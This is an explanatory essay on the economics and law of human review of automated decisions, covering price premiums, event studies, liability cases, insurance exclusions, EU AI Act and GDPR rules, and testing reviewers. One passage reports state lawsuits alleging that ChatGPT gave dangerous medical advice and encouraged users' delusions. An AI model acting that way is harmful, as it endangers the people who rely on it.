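In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) used bidding to test whether buyers value human involvement for its own sake. In three studies, 1,025 people designed simple computer games with an AI coding agent, bid to play games, or did both. An AI working alone made other games. In the first study, buyers bid an average of $0.47 for the AI's games and $0.37 for those people designed with the agent. Professional designers also did worse than the AI.

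Buyers who did not know who had designed each game bid 6.8 cents more for the AI's games, and buyers who knew bid 6.0 cents more. Knowing the designer therefore made no detectable difference, although it should have helped the human designers if people valued human work as such. The buyers who knew had noticed the information, because they correctly recalled who designed 93% of the games.

This result may not apply to human oversight, because designing a game is different from reviewing decisions, and a dull game does no harm. A patient might pay for a doctor to check a diagnosis out of fear of a serious mistake, whether or not they prefer human work. But if the result holds more widely, companies can sell human review only by convincing buyers that it prevents errors.

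### Prices with and without a person

Several companies sell the same service in both forms. These are approximate American prices from 2025:

| Service | Software alone | With a person | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betterment account holding $100,000 | $250 a year | $650 a year | Gives financial advice on request |
| Vanguard account holding $100,000 | $150 to $200 a year | $300 a year | Helps to make and update a financial plan |
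| TurboTax tax return | List price of the software | $50 to $100 more | Answers questions and can check the return before filing |
| Translation of 1,000 words | $0.12 | $50 to $100 for editing; $100 to $250 for a fully human translation | Corrects the machine's text, or writes a new one |

The investment accounts provide the least evidence about oversight. In both, software still handles much of the routine work, such as keeping the mix of shares and bonds on target. The adviser helps the customer decide when to retire or whether to pay off a mortgage, and may stop them from selling everything in a crash. Betterment raised the annual fee for its adviser-supported account from 0.40% of the balance to 0.65%, while the fee for its automated account stayed at 0.25%, so the extra charge for a human adviser grew from 0.15% to 0.40%. Betterment requires a balance of $100,000 for the more expensive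 account, so people with small savings cannot buy it.

Tax software that includes help from a human expert is closer to human review, and demand for it has grown quickly. Intuit, which owns TurboTax, earned about $2.0 billion in revenue from such products in the year to July 2025, 47% more than a year earlier. The number of customers using them rose by 24%, so revenue per customer grew by about 19%. Intuit's other consumer tax revenue appears to have fallen by roughly 5%.

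This is strong evidence that consumers will pay for a human expert when they bear the cost of errors. Taxpayers are responsible for mistakes in their returns, whoever or whatever prepared them. If an expert adds $80 to the price, the check is worth buying for anyone who thinks it has at least a 4% chance of preventing a $2,000 mistake. However, Intuit's figure includes customers who have an expert prepare the whole return. They are paying to avoid the work, and Intuit does not report how much of the revenue comes from review alone.

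Translation comes closest to having a market price for human review of a machine's output. Raw machine translation costs about a hundredth of a cent a word. Having a translator edit it costs several hundred times as much, but about half the price of a human translation. Companies still buy editing for contracts, medical instructions and advertising, where one wrong word can be expensive, and use raw output for product reviews and internal email. This is risk-based review in which the customer decides which texts a translator checks.

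The buyer of a translation often cannot read the language it is in, and so may be unable to tell an editor who fixes every error from one who only skims the text. Akerlof described the same problem with used cars. Some clients pay a second translator to check a sample. Others rely on certification to standards such as ISO 18587, which covers the process of editing machine translation and the editor's qualifications but not the share of errors the editor catches. As machine translation improves, clients expect larger discounts for editing, and a translator paid less per word has to work faster. Clients can then get less checking for the premium than they used to, even if the contract is still for full editing.

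### What organizations ask of their suppliers

Organizations can require human oversight in their contracts. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to provide human oversight, trained operators and a way to appeal when they use high-impact AI, such as software that largely decides who receives a benefit. A companion memo covered how agencies buy AI. The European Union's model clauses for public buyers, updated the same year, require suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively.

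Such terms make oversight a condition of bidding, but a vendor whose reviewers catch 90% of errors gains no advantage over one whose reviewers catch 10% unless the buyer also scores the quality of review. There is little public evidence that buyers give such scores much weight. Suppose a buyer scores bids out of 100, with up to 5 points for human oversight and up to 40 for price, calculated as 40 times the lowest price divided by the bidder's price. A vendor that could have matched the lowest price but charges 25% more to cover its reviewers gets 32 points for price instead of 40, so it loses 8 points to gain at most 5 for oversight.

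A buyer can charge vendors for errors instead of judging their reviewers. Suppose a retailer charges its vendor $40 for each wrong refund decision. At the error rates used earlier, a careful vendor gets 0.8% of decisions wrong and pays an average of 32 cents per decision, while a nominal vendor gets 2% wrong and pays 80 cents. Careful review therefore saves the vendor 48 cents per decision, and the vendor will provide it if it costs less than that. If a review costs 60 cents, the vendor still won't check every decision, and the retailer wouldn't want it to, because the retailer would have to cover the cost. The contract doesn't account for shoppers' losses unless the retailer includes them in the charge.

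### Share prices after AI failures

If investors expect an AI failure to cost a company money, its shares should fall when they hear the news. Researchers measure this with event studies. Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026), in *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions*, describe the usual method. An analyst first estimates how a company's shares normally move with the market and its industry, then uses that relationship to predict the return on the day of the news:

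abnormal return = actual return − (a + b · market return + g · industry return)

Here a is the share's average return when neither the market nor the industry moves, and b and g measure how strongly the return follows the market and the industry, respectively. Suppose a and g are zero and b is 1.2. If the market falls by 1%, the model predicts that the company's shares will fall by 1.2%. If they fall by 4%, the other 2.8 percentage points are the estimated effect of news about the company, or $280 million for a company worth $10 billion.

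Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, applied the method to 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. The failures reduced the companies' value on average. Small companies lost proportionally more than large ones, and recent failures did more damage than older ones. Investors reacted most strongly to failures of accuracy, then to failures of safety, privacy and fairness, in that order.

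That order fits the difference between harm to the company and harm to outsiders. An inaccurate service drives away paying customers, whereas unfair treatment may mostly hurt people who never become customers, such as rejected loan applicants. A company guided by its share price would therefore have its reviewers work on accuracy before fairness.

*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) found a much larger loss among five American companies. Their shares lost an average of 21% in the short term, after adjusting for normal movements, while the financial industry as a whole lost 0.13% over three days. A single company could account for most of the 21% average. If one had lost 90% and the others just under 4% each, the average would be the same. The companies with AI incidents had weaker cash flow and a higher risk of bankruptcy than those without.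 The incidents may have caused this, but companies already in trouble may also be more likely to have incidents.

A large fall in share price can reflect only the money a company has already lost. Knight Capital's shares lost about three quarters of their value in the two days after its trading failure in August 2012, and investors could see that the company was worth less without judging its oversight.

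Research on cyberattacks gives reason for caution about average losses. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* found no statistically significant loss across the market for incidents from 2012 to 2022 after two corrections. One accounts for share prices swinging more than usual around an incident. The other accounts for shares moving together, which means that several incidents in the same week are not fully independent evidence. Without these corrections, an analyst can mistake ordinary price movements for investors penalizing a company. Some results for AI failures could contain the same error.

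Event studies are also poor at showing whether a loss lasts. If a share price typically moves 2% a day for reasons unrelated to the event, it typically moves about 3.5% over three days and 32% over a year. With 120 independent events, the average loss must exceed about 0.6% over three days, or about 6% over a year, to be distinguishable from chance. A study of this size could therefore miss a permanent loss smaller than 6%.

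The method also requires an event, such as a news report of a failure, that investors can react to on a known date. The refund company in the earlier example makes 2,000 wrong decisions a month, but no newspaper reports any one of them, so there is no date on which to measure a change in its share price. Even when a share price clearly falls after a reported failure, the fall reflects only what investors expected the failure to cost the company. They may be wrong, and their estimate leaves out harm to other people unless they think the company will have to pay for it.

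### Share prices after job cuts

On February 26, 2026, Block, which owns the payment services Square and Cash App, announced that it would cut more than 4,000 jobs, nearly half its workforce. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, told shareholders that a much smaller team using AI tools could do more and do it better. Block's shares rose from a close of $54.53 to nearly $69 in after-hours trading, according to Fortune (2026).

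Block's value rose by about 26%, or roughly $9 billion. If we assume, for illustration, that each job cost Block $250,000 a year, the cuts would save $1 billion a year, and the rise in value would equal nine years of savings before tax. Savings on wages could therefore explain much of the rise, unlike the jump in Tesla's shares when it removed its safety monitors.

An event study could not separate the effect of the cuts from that of Block's other news. The company reported 24% growth in quarterly gross profit on the same day, and investors may have been responding partly to that. The reason for the cuts is also in dispute. Bloomberg's *Dorsey’s 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing* (2026) reports suspicions that companies use AI as an excuse for ordinary cost-cutting. Block did not say how many of the 4,000 people had checked automated decisions, so it is unclear whether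 the smaller payroll that investors rewarded meant less oversight.

The gain has lasted so far. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block, Inc (XYZ) Stock News & Articles* later showed a price of $78.90, about 45% above the level before the announcement, though other events in between also affected the price. *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services* (Adams, 2026) reports that Block's earnings beat analysts' estimates in August, and that Dorsey said the company was developing and releasing products faster with about half the staff. Those results do not show whether customers with a disputed payment now get a worse answer.

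In January 2025 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered Block to pay up to $175 million in refunds and penalties, partly because it had not properly investigated fraud reported by Cash App users. The maximum is equal to about 2% of the one-evening rise in Block's market value.

Investors do not react to most such cuts as they did to Block's. Mark Ma, a business researcher, and colleagues studied hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by American companies over five years. He reports in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) that the average return after an AI-related layoff announcement was close to zero. Ma thinks the cuts have hidden costs, especially because employees who fear for their jobs become hostile to AI, which is associated with lower productivity. Goldman Sachs analysts found that share prices fell by an average of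 2% after recent layoffs that companies attributed to causes such as automation, according to Fortune (2025). Investors used to welcome restructuring layoffs.

A widely repeated CNBC count makes share losses after AI-linked layoffs look worse than they were. Briefs reports that 13 of 23 large American companies that linked layoffs to AI were trading lower by May 15, 2026 than on the day of the announcement, and that these 13 had fallen by about 25% on average. That average leaves out the other ten companies. If their shares had risen by 32.5% on average, the average change across all 23 would have been zero. The count also doesn't adjust for market or industry movements, and it covers periods of very different lengths. Salesforce's shares fell by about 32% after it cut 4,000 support jobs, but investors may have been worried that AI would replace the software it sells.

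Investors do not reliably welcome AI either. In *Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?*, Keil, Martin and Schiereck examined 526 AI investment announcements by large European companies between 2015 and 2024, and found that share prices fell by an average of 0.176% over three days. These results suggest that removing human reviewers is a poor bet for a manager who wants to please shareholders.

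### Why a share price can reward the wrong cut

Savings on wages appear in a company's accounts within months, while the cost of errors may take years to appear. Suppose a lender dismisses reviewers who cost $10 million a year. It then approves more bad loans, which cost it $15 million a year from the fourth year on. If investors discount future money by 10% a year, the savings are worth $100 million today and the losses about $113 million, so dismissing the reviewers reduces the company's value by about $13 million.

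Investors would sell if they knew all this, but they see the $10 million saving in the next accounts, and nobody publishes the number of extra bad loans. If they count only the savings, the company's value rises by $100 million. A chief executive who leaves after three years can sell shares at the higher price and never report a loss from the decision.

Professional investors know that managers do this, and some will assume that a cut has hidden costs. The muted average reaction to AI-related layoffs suggests that many assume this. But their suspicion does not help a careful company if they cannot tell whether the reviewers it dismissed were useful.

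### What companies tell investors

Companies listed in the United States describe their main risks in an annual report, the 10-K, and disclose important events between annual reports in a shorter filing, the 8-K. Foreign companies file a 6-K instead of an 8-K. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that 72% of the large companies in the S&P 500 disclosed at least one material AI risk in their annual reports in 2025, up from 12% in 2023.

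Strauss and O'Reilly (2025), in *Govern AI Like a Market, Not a Messiah*, dismiss most of what listed companies disclose about AI as "only platitudes". A warning that AI may produce inaccurate results applies to every company that uses AI, so it gives investors no reason to prefer one company over another. Strauss and O'Reilly start from Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology and conclude that its risks come from ordinary commercial pressure, which financial regulators already know how to handle.

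They propose that the SEC add AI incidents to the events that require an 8-K, as it did for cyberattacks in 2023. Reportable incidents would include widespread model failures, major outages, compensation to many customers, and important changes to safeguards. Annual reports would describe how the company governs its AI, which suppliers it depends on, and what controls it has. An investor who learned that a lender had dismissed most of its loan reviewers could then ask what had replaced them.

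*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) tests whether companies now report AI incidents. It searches the 8-K and 6-K filings of companies involved in 1,901 incidents, generally up to 90 days after each incident entered the record. A filing counts as a response if it reports a consequence for the company, such as a recall, a lawsuit or an investigation, or an action the company took because of the incident, such as a fix or a change of management. The filing does not have to mention AI, so the test includes companies that describe a failed algorithm simply as a loss. However, it can miss bad loan decisions, which would usually come to light long after the 90 days.

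*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) tests whether news coverage of AI risk affects the returns investors expect. The study sorted 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles about AI risk from 2016 to 2025 into topics and examined how different shares respond to each. It found enough coverage to study four kinds of risk: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm. At least one of these, but not all, affected returns. The study drew on a list of AI risks maintained by researchers at MIT. That list also includes overreliance on AI and system failure, which are the risks human reviewers are supposed to reduce, but neither is among the four.

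Better disclosure would mainly help where errors eventually cost the company money. Strauss and O'Reilly propose that companies report material information, meaning what a reasonable investor would want to know about the company's operations, customers and earnings. An increase in a lender's bad loans would be material. An insurer that saves $587 on each wrong denial, as in the earlier example, has nothing adverse to report until patients sue or a regulator intervenes.

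## Liability, insurance and regulation: making the operator bear the cost

An insurer that saves money on a wrong denial has no financial reason to catch it until a court or regulator makes the denial expensive. Liability law can do this by making a company pay for the harm its decisions cause. In the decision rule, damages raise L, the private cost of an uncaught error, toward the full cost to everyone.

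Each error by the refund company in the earlier examples does $400 of harm, of which the company bears $40. If courts make it compensate a share p of victims for the other $360, then on average

L = $40 + p · $360

At an error rate of 2%, the company already has people check the flagged tenth of its decisions, because doing so saves money even if it owes no damages. Checking the other 90,000 would cost $54,000 a month and catch 360 errors, so it would save money only if L exceeds $150.

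| Error rate | Review that is best for the company | L | Share of victims compensated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Flagged decisions | Below $150 | Below 31% |
| 2% | All decisions | Above $150 | Above 31% |
| 0.2% | A small random sample | Below $71 | Below 9% |
| 0.2% | Flagged decisions | Above $71 | Above 9% |

If every victim received full compensation, the company would choose the amount of review that is best for everyone.

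### Negligence and strict liability

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand wrote in 1947 that reasonable care means taking any precaution that costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. By that test, the refund company is negligent at a 2% error rate unless it reviews every decision.

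In theory, both rules lead to the same amount of review if the court can measure how well the reviewers work, but a court may be able to see only that a person approved each decision. The table gives the refund company's monthly costs, assuming that every victim sues and that a negligent company pays for all the harm. A nominal approval takes three seconds and costs about 3 cents.

| Review | Strict liability | Negligence, if the court can judge the quality of review | Negligence, if the court sees only approvals |
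|---|---|---|---|
| None | $800,000 | $800,000 | $800,000 |
| Careful for flagged decisions, nominal for the rest | $473,000 | $473,000 | $55,400 |
| Careful for all decisions | $380,000 | $92,000 | $92,000 |

Careful review of every decision is the cheapest choice in the first two columns. In the last column, the company saves $36,600 a month by having reviewers approve unflagged decisions without properly checking them. Strict liability avoids this weakness because nominal review does not reduce the damages. It also makes the company pay for errors that even careful reviewers miss, which gives it a reason to improve the software or automate fewer decisions.

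Strict liability has its own drawback, because a company that must pay for every error may withdraw a useful service or go back to human decisions that are worse but carry less legal risk. Lobel's argument for automation would then be a reason to apply the same liability to human and automated decisions.

### Why many victims never collect

Damages change a company's behavior only if victims can win them. A rejected job applicant usually sees only their own rejection, and would need data on thousands of others to tell whether the software treats older applicants worse. If only one victim in five can prove a case, courts could in principle restore the full incentive by awarding five times the harm. Most legal systems allow damages greater than the harm only in limited circumstances.

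Other errors are easy to prove but too small to pursue. Someone who has lost $360 will not spend $2,000 on a lawyer. Class actions solve this by combining many claims, but many American companies have customers agree in advance to individual arbitration.

Very large harms create the opposite problem, because a firm cannot pay more than it has. Economists call a firm judgment-proof when its assets are too small to cover the harm it could cause. Suppose a firm with $10 million in assets runs a system that has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of doing $1 billion of damage. The expected harm is $1 million a year, but the firm's expected loss is only $10,000. It would therefore refuse to spend $50,000 a year on oversight that removed the danger entirely.

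### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about discounted fares for people traveling after a death in the family. The chatbot said he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. It linked to a page with Air Canada's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. The airline refused the refund and later offered a C$200 coupon.

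Air Canada suggested to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this in February 2024, holding that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had been negligent in not taking reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

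The ruling is useful to other customers, although it does not bind other courts. Its direct effect on L is small. If having a person check a chatbot's answer costs C$5, checking saves money only if more than about one conversation in 160 would otherwise lead to an award like Moffatt's. Very few customers would spend more than a year on such a claim. The worldwide press coverage probably cost Air Canada more than the award, but the next airline to lose such a case will get less coverage. Correcting the chatbot's information on bereavement fares would also be much cheaper than having people read its conversations.

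### Workday and the liability of vendors

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. He sued Workday, rather than the employers, for discrimination.

Workday replied that its customers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated applicant screening to its software. In May 2025 the judge allowed Mobley to pursue the age discrimination claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. That decision was preliminary and did not settle whether the software discriminates.

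Suing the vendor can overcome some of the weaknesses of liability. A single employer may reject too few people to reveal a pattern, but a vendor's records cover all its customers. Workday told the court that its software had been used to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue. If one in 10,000 of those rejections had been unlawful and worth $5,000 in damages, the total would be $550 million, enough to justify a great deal of checking. However, only eligible applicants who join the case could claim.

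Employers also gain little under discrimination law by adding a nominal reviewer. A claim like Mobley's depends on whether a screening practice puts a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage, which it can do even if a recruiter clicks "approve".

### State lawsuits and the Federal Trade Commission

Public authorities can sue over harms that individuals lack the means or reason to pursue. Tech Policy Press reported that eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, following Florida's suit in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions. OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for young users and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

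The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed the same month that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News. Axios reported that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and that Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. Opening an inquiry does not establish wrongdoing, but the prospect of penalties can raise L before a court rules.

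These actions mainly concern what AI companies promised and how they designed their products. A person cannot read every chatbot reply before it reaches the user, so if the actions succeed, companies would probably improve their automated safeguards and have people review more flagged conversations.

An older FTC case concerned poor oversight. From 2012 to 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. When the software reported a match, employees followed customers, searched them or called the police, and many of the matches were wrong. The FTC said that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy or properly trained the employees who acted on it. In December 2023, the company agreed to a five-year ban on using facial recognition for security. The FTC held the company responsible even though its employees, rather than the software, made the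 accusations.

### Insurance

A company that buys liability insurance pays a fixed premium in place of an uncertain loss. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) argue that insurers can promote safer AI through prices, conditions for cover and exclusions. They cite the precedent of cyber insurance, in which insurers charge less for good security and refuse to cover companies whose security is too weak. They also describe owners of commercial buildings who put on new roofs to lower their premiums.

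Insurance can have the opposite effect if the premium does not depend on the quality of review. Suppose the refund company has to compensate every victim, but an insurer pays all except $20 of each $360 award. L falls from $400 to $60, and the company stops reviewing unflagged decisions. If it reviewed them carefully, it would lose $32,400 a month, while the insurer would save $122,400 in claims. A premium discount between those amounts would leave both better off, but the insurer would have to know that the reviewers were catching errors, which is much harder to check than the condition of a roof.

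Some insurers exclude AI instead. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude harm caused by generative AI. The insurer W.R. Berkley has written a broader exclusion for other business policies, including those that cover professional mistakes. A company without cover pays for its own errors, so an exclusion strengthens its incentive to review AI output as long as it can afford the damages, but leaves victims unpaid if it cannot.

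Insurers have particular trouble with AI because many companies build on the same few models. One fault can lead to thousands of claims at once, but insurers normally rely on most customers not making a claim in a given year. Tomei and colleagues add that it is hard to assess how a model will fail when nobody can fully explain how it works.

Other insurers now sell cover for AI errors. Munich Re has offered policies against poor AI performance since 2018. Armilla, a Canadian company, launched one in 2025 through insurers at Lloyd's of London. The Armilla policy can pay out if a system's accuracy falls well below its initial level, for example from 95% to 85%. The initial 5% error rate would not trigger a payment, so the policy mainly rewards a company for noticing when its system gets worse.

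The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, links insurance to a certificate for AI agents. Its standard includes flagging high-risk outputs for human review. This gives a company a reason to have a review process but does not reward it for catching a high share of errors. No insurer appears to publish a discount based on measured reviewer performance, though insurers may take review into account in individual quotes, which are rarely public.

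### What the main rules require, and when

Rules can require oversight even where L is too low to make it profitable. Several of the most important rules for automated decisions have deadlines close together, and lawmakers have already moved some of those deadlines.

| Rule | Main requirement | Date | Delay or amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People can effectively oversee high-risk systems | December 2, 2027; August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products | Delayed in July 2026 |
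| EU Product Liability Directive | Strict liability for defective products, including software | National laws due December 9, 2026 | Original deadline |
| EU Platform Work Directive | A person decides on suspensions and dismissals | National laws due December 2, 2026 | Original deadline |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Limits on important decisions made solely by software | In force since 2018 | Amendment under negotiation |
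| California privacy rules | Notice, opt-out or appeal, and explanation for important automated decisions | In force since January 2026; existing users have until January 1, 2027 | Phased in |

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret their output, override them and stop them. The strength of the oversight should match the risk, so the law does not generally require a person to approve every decision. But when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, except in some police and border uses. If each reviewer wrongly confirms 40% of false matches, two who work independently will both confirm only 16%, but if the second copies the first, the rate stays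 at 40%.

A separate article requires deployers to assign oversight to trained staff with enough authority. Breaching these duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

The oversight duty was due to apply to stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring and credit, on August 2, 2026. An amending law that took effect on July 27 delayed this by 16 months, National Law Review reports, but did not change the wording of Article 14. According to the European Parliament's summary *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), one reason for the delay was that European standards bodies had missed their deadlines for the technical standards that companies will use to show compliance. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act asks too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that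 they mainly bought time.

The Product Liability Directive applies strict liability to software, so a person injured by a defective AI product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving carelessness. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The manufacturer stays fully liable to the victim even if someone else's mistake contributed to the injury, so it could not avoid liability by blaming, for example, a hospital employee who failed to catch the error.

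The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination, so a customer refused a refund or an applicant refused a loan cannot claim under it. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made some of those claims easier to prove, but it announced in February 2025 that it was withdrawing the proposal and has not proposed a replacement.

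The Platform Work Directive covers dismissals like those Uber drivers fought in Amsterdam. Only a person may decide to suspend or close a worker's account, and the platform must answer a request for review within two weeks. Platforms must also give their reviewers the training and authority to override the software, and may not punish them for doing so, because a reviewer who fears for their job has a strong reason to agree with the software. Workers will have to rely on national laws to enforce these rights against a platform, so they will have to wait if their country misses the deadline for passing those laws.

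### How an exemption rewards a nominal human

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions made solely by software. Wilson and colleagues point out that most automated decision systems probably involve a person somewhere, and that the people affected may then lose Article 22's protection without learning what that person did. They also note that the abandoned AI Liability Directive would have excluded systems in which a human played a role, giving companies the same incentive to say a person was in the loop.

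Suppose a rule requires the refund company to provide notices, explanations and appeals for automated decisions, at a cost of 20 cents a decision, but exempts decisions approved by a person. People already review the flagged tenth carefully. Exempting the other 90,000 decisions would save the company $18,000 a month in compliance costs.

Nominal approval of those decisions costs $3,000, leaving the company with a net gain of $15,000. Careful review costs $54,000 and prevents $14,400 of the company's own losses, so the company loses $21,600 even with the exemption. Under the rule, the company therefore profits from employing a reviewer who catches nothing, while customers lose their notices and appeals.

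Careful review would be cheaper only if the expected penalty for nominal review exceeded $36,600 a month, or about $439,000 a year. If a regulator has a one-in-twenty chance of discovering the practice each year, the penalty would have to be at least $8.8 million. That is below the maximum fine for breaching the AI Act's oversight duties, but far above the €584,000 Uber had to pay in the Dutch case.

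Lawmakers and courts have tried to close this gap by defining what the person must do, as in California's test of whether a person is really involved. In December 2023 the EU's highest court ruled on the credit scores that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied to lenders. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The rule therefore still applies when a bank employee signs off on whatever the score implies.

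The AI Act mostly avoids the problem, because its oversight duty does not depend on whether the software decides alone. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) says that a high-risk system stays in that category under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) even if a person takes part in the decision. A smaller incentive may remain. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, notes that human involvement can still help show that a system qualifies for an exemption, for instance because the system only improves work that a person has already completed.

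The EU may yet change Article 22. In November 2025 the Commission proposed, as part of a wider amendment of European data law, making it easier to justify a fully automated decision as necessary for a contract, even if a person could have made it. Operators would then have less reason to add a nominal human reviewer, but also less reason to employ a real one. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found that an early compromise among member states appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. The member states agreed their position on October 21, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), so the existing text remains in force.

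### A model of penalties and effective oversight

Until the AI Act's oversight duty applies, business customers who want real review have to secure it largely by contract. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, models whether they can. The "penalty" in the model is a set sum that the vendor promises by contract to pay the customer if the service fails, not a fine from a regulator. Bauer proposes that a vendor with capable reviewers can afford to promise a larger sum than one without them. Customers could therefore use the size of the promise to judge whether a vendor has capable reviewers, which they cannot see from the output.

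The promise must be large enough to allow for failures that the customer cannot prove. If a failure costs the customer v and the customer can prove a share θ of failures, the vendor has to promise at least

v / θ

In the model, θ falls when the AI that checks the work makes the same errors as the AI that produced it, because neither reveals the mistake. Suppose a customer could prove 85% of failures without shared errors, but shared errors hide 40% of those. Then θ is 0.51, and a failure that costs $100,000 requires a promise of about $196,000. Bauer cites research in which two language models that both answered a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

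Two limits can make that promise worthless. A vendor cannot pay more than its money and insurance allow, and a court may refuse to enforce a sum far above the loss. Since 2015, English courts have enforced such clauses unless they are out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the customer. Bauer assumes that courts would accept the vendor's maintenance of human capability as such an interest, but only in markets where these promises can actually distinguish capable vendors from others. This makes the law depend on the market and the market on the law:

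next m = 1 + λ · F(m)

Here m is the multiple of the loss that people expect courts to enforce. F(m) is the share of cases in which that multiple is enough to distinguish good vendors. λ, which Bauer sets at 3 for England, is the most that courts will add to plain compensation.

If people expect courts to enforce payment of twice the loss, the promise works in 46% of cases, and the expected multiple rises to 2.38 and then keeps rising until it reaches 4. If they expect 1.5 times the loss, the promise works in about 1% of cases, and the multiple falls to 1.03 and soon settles at 1. These two end points, 1 and 4, are England's stable fixed points, where the multiple no longer changes. Expectations above 1.77 lead to 4, and those below it lead to 1. At a multiple of 1, no promise can distinguish a careful vendor from a nominal one, because every customer has some failures that it cannot prove.

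In the model, the insurance exclusions of 2026 could do lasting damage as well as leave some losses unpaid. If vendors lose cover and can pay only 1.5 times the loss, their promises stop working and courts see no interest to protect. After three periods at that level, the multiple continues to fall to 1 even if insurance returns. A withdrawal of one period has no lasting effect. Bauer verified with a computer-checked proof that this result follows from the model's assumptions, but the proof does not show whether courts behave that way.

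The assumptions are strong. No court is known to have accepted human capability as a legitimate interest in this sense, and a single ruling against it in a country would remove the higher fixed point there. Bauer calibrates the figures instead of estimating them from contracts, and the dividing line ranges from about 1.6 to 2.2 across the alternative versions. The English maximum of 4 comes from one dispute over interest on a loan. Bauer also runs a compliance advisory firm, which the paper declares as an interest.

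American courts generally compare such clauses only with the expected or actual loss, so the model's multiple for American courts is always 1. Companies can sometimes avoid the problem by writing the clause as a price adjustment, which English penalty law does not cover. Where this works, the loss from the trap is at most the cost of drafting such a contract.

The model is most useful for showing when a simple charge for errors is too small. A retailer that charges its vendor $40 for each wrong refund decision gives the right incentive if it finds every error. If it finds only one in four, it has to charge $160 for each error it finds, and the vendor may argue in court that this is a penalty.

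### Testing reviewers when the law requires them

The main objection to all these mandates is that they can add cost without improving accuracy. The earlier evidence supports this, since reviewers often worsened the results of a system that was more accurate than they were. Suppose a law made the refund company review every decision after its software's error rate had fallen to 0.2%. Reviewers who caught 60% of errors would correct 120 a month, but if they also overturned 1% of correct decisions, they would create 998 new errors. At $400 per error, the net harm would be about $351,000 a month, plus $60,000 in reviewers' wages.

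Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system effectively, but does not specify what share of errors they must catch. A regulator can check that the company assigned and trained someone to oversee the system, but Bauer considers this poor evidence that the person is capable of doing so. Bauer cites a study of 40 clinicians reading knee scans, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

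Walter's proposal to test oversight separately for each use suggests a better rule, under which the company would have to show that its reviewers improve decisions.

A test of reviewers has to include many correct decisions as well as planted errors. Without correct decisions, it can't measure wrongful overrides, and a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score. For the refund company's reviewers, the highest acceptable rate of wrongful overrides was about 1.2% when they checked every decision, before counting their wages. A reviewer at that limit would wrongly overturn two or three of 200 correct decisions, which is too few to distinguish them from a reviewer with half that rate. With 5,000 correct decisions, the first reviewer would wrongly overturn about 61 and the second about 31.

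At 60 cents a review, such a test would cost the refund company about $3,100 with 200 planted errors added. The same test with doctors who charge $50 a case would cost $260,000, so insurers might have to pool their results or accept less certainty. An independent body should choose the cases, since a company could otherwise pick easy ones. It should also keep them secret and mix them with ordinary work, because reviewers who know they are being tested will read more carefully.

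A company that fails the test could retrain its reviewers, give them more time or send them different cases. If none of that helped, the company should be able to replace the reviews with a safeguard that works better, such as automatic limits or an appeal to a specialist. European standards bodies could include such a test in the standards they are still drafting. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI, and it covers how companies manage quality in general.
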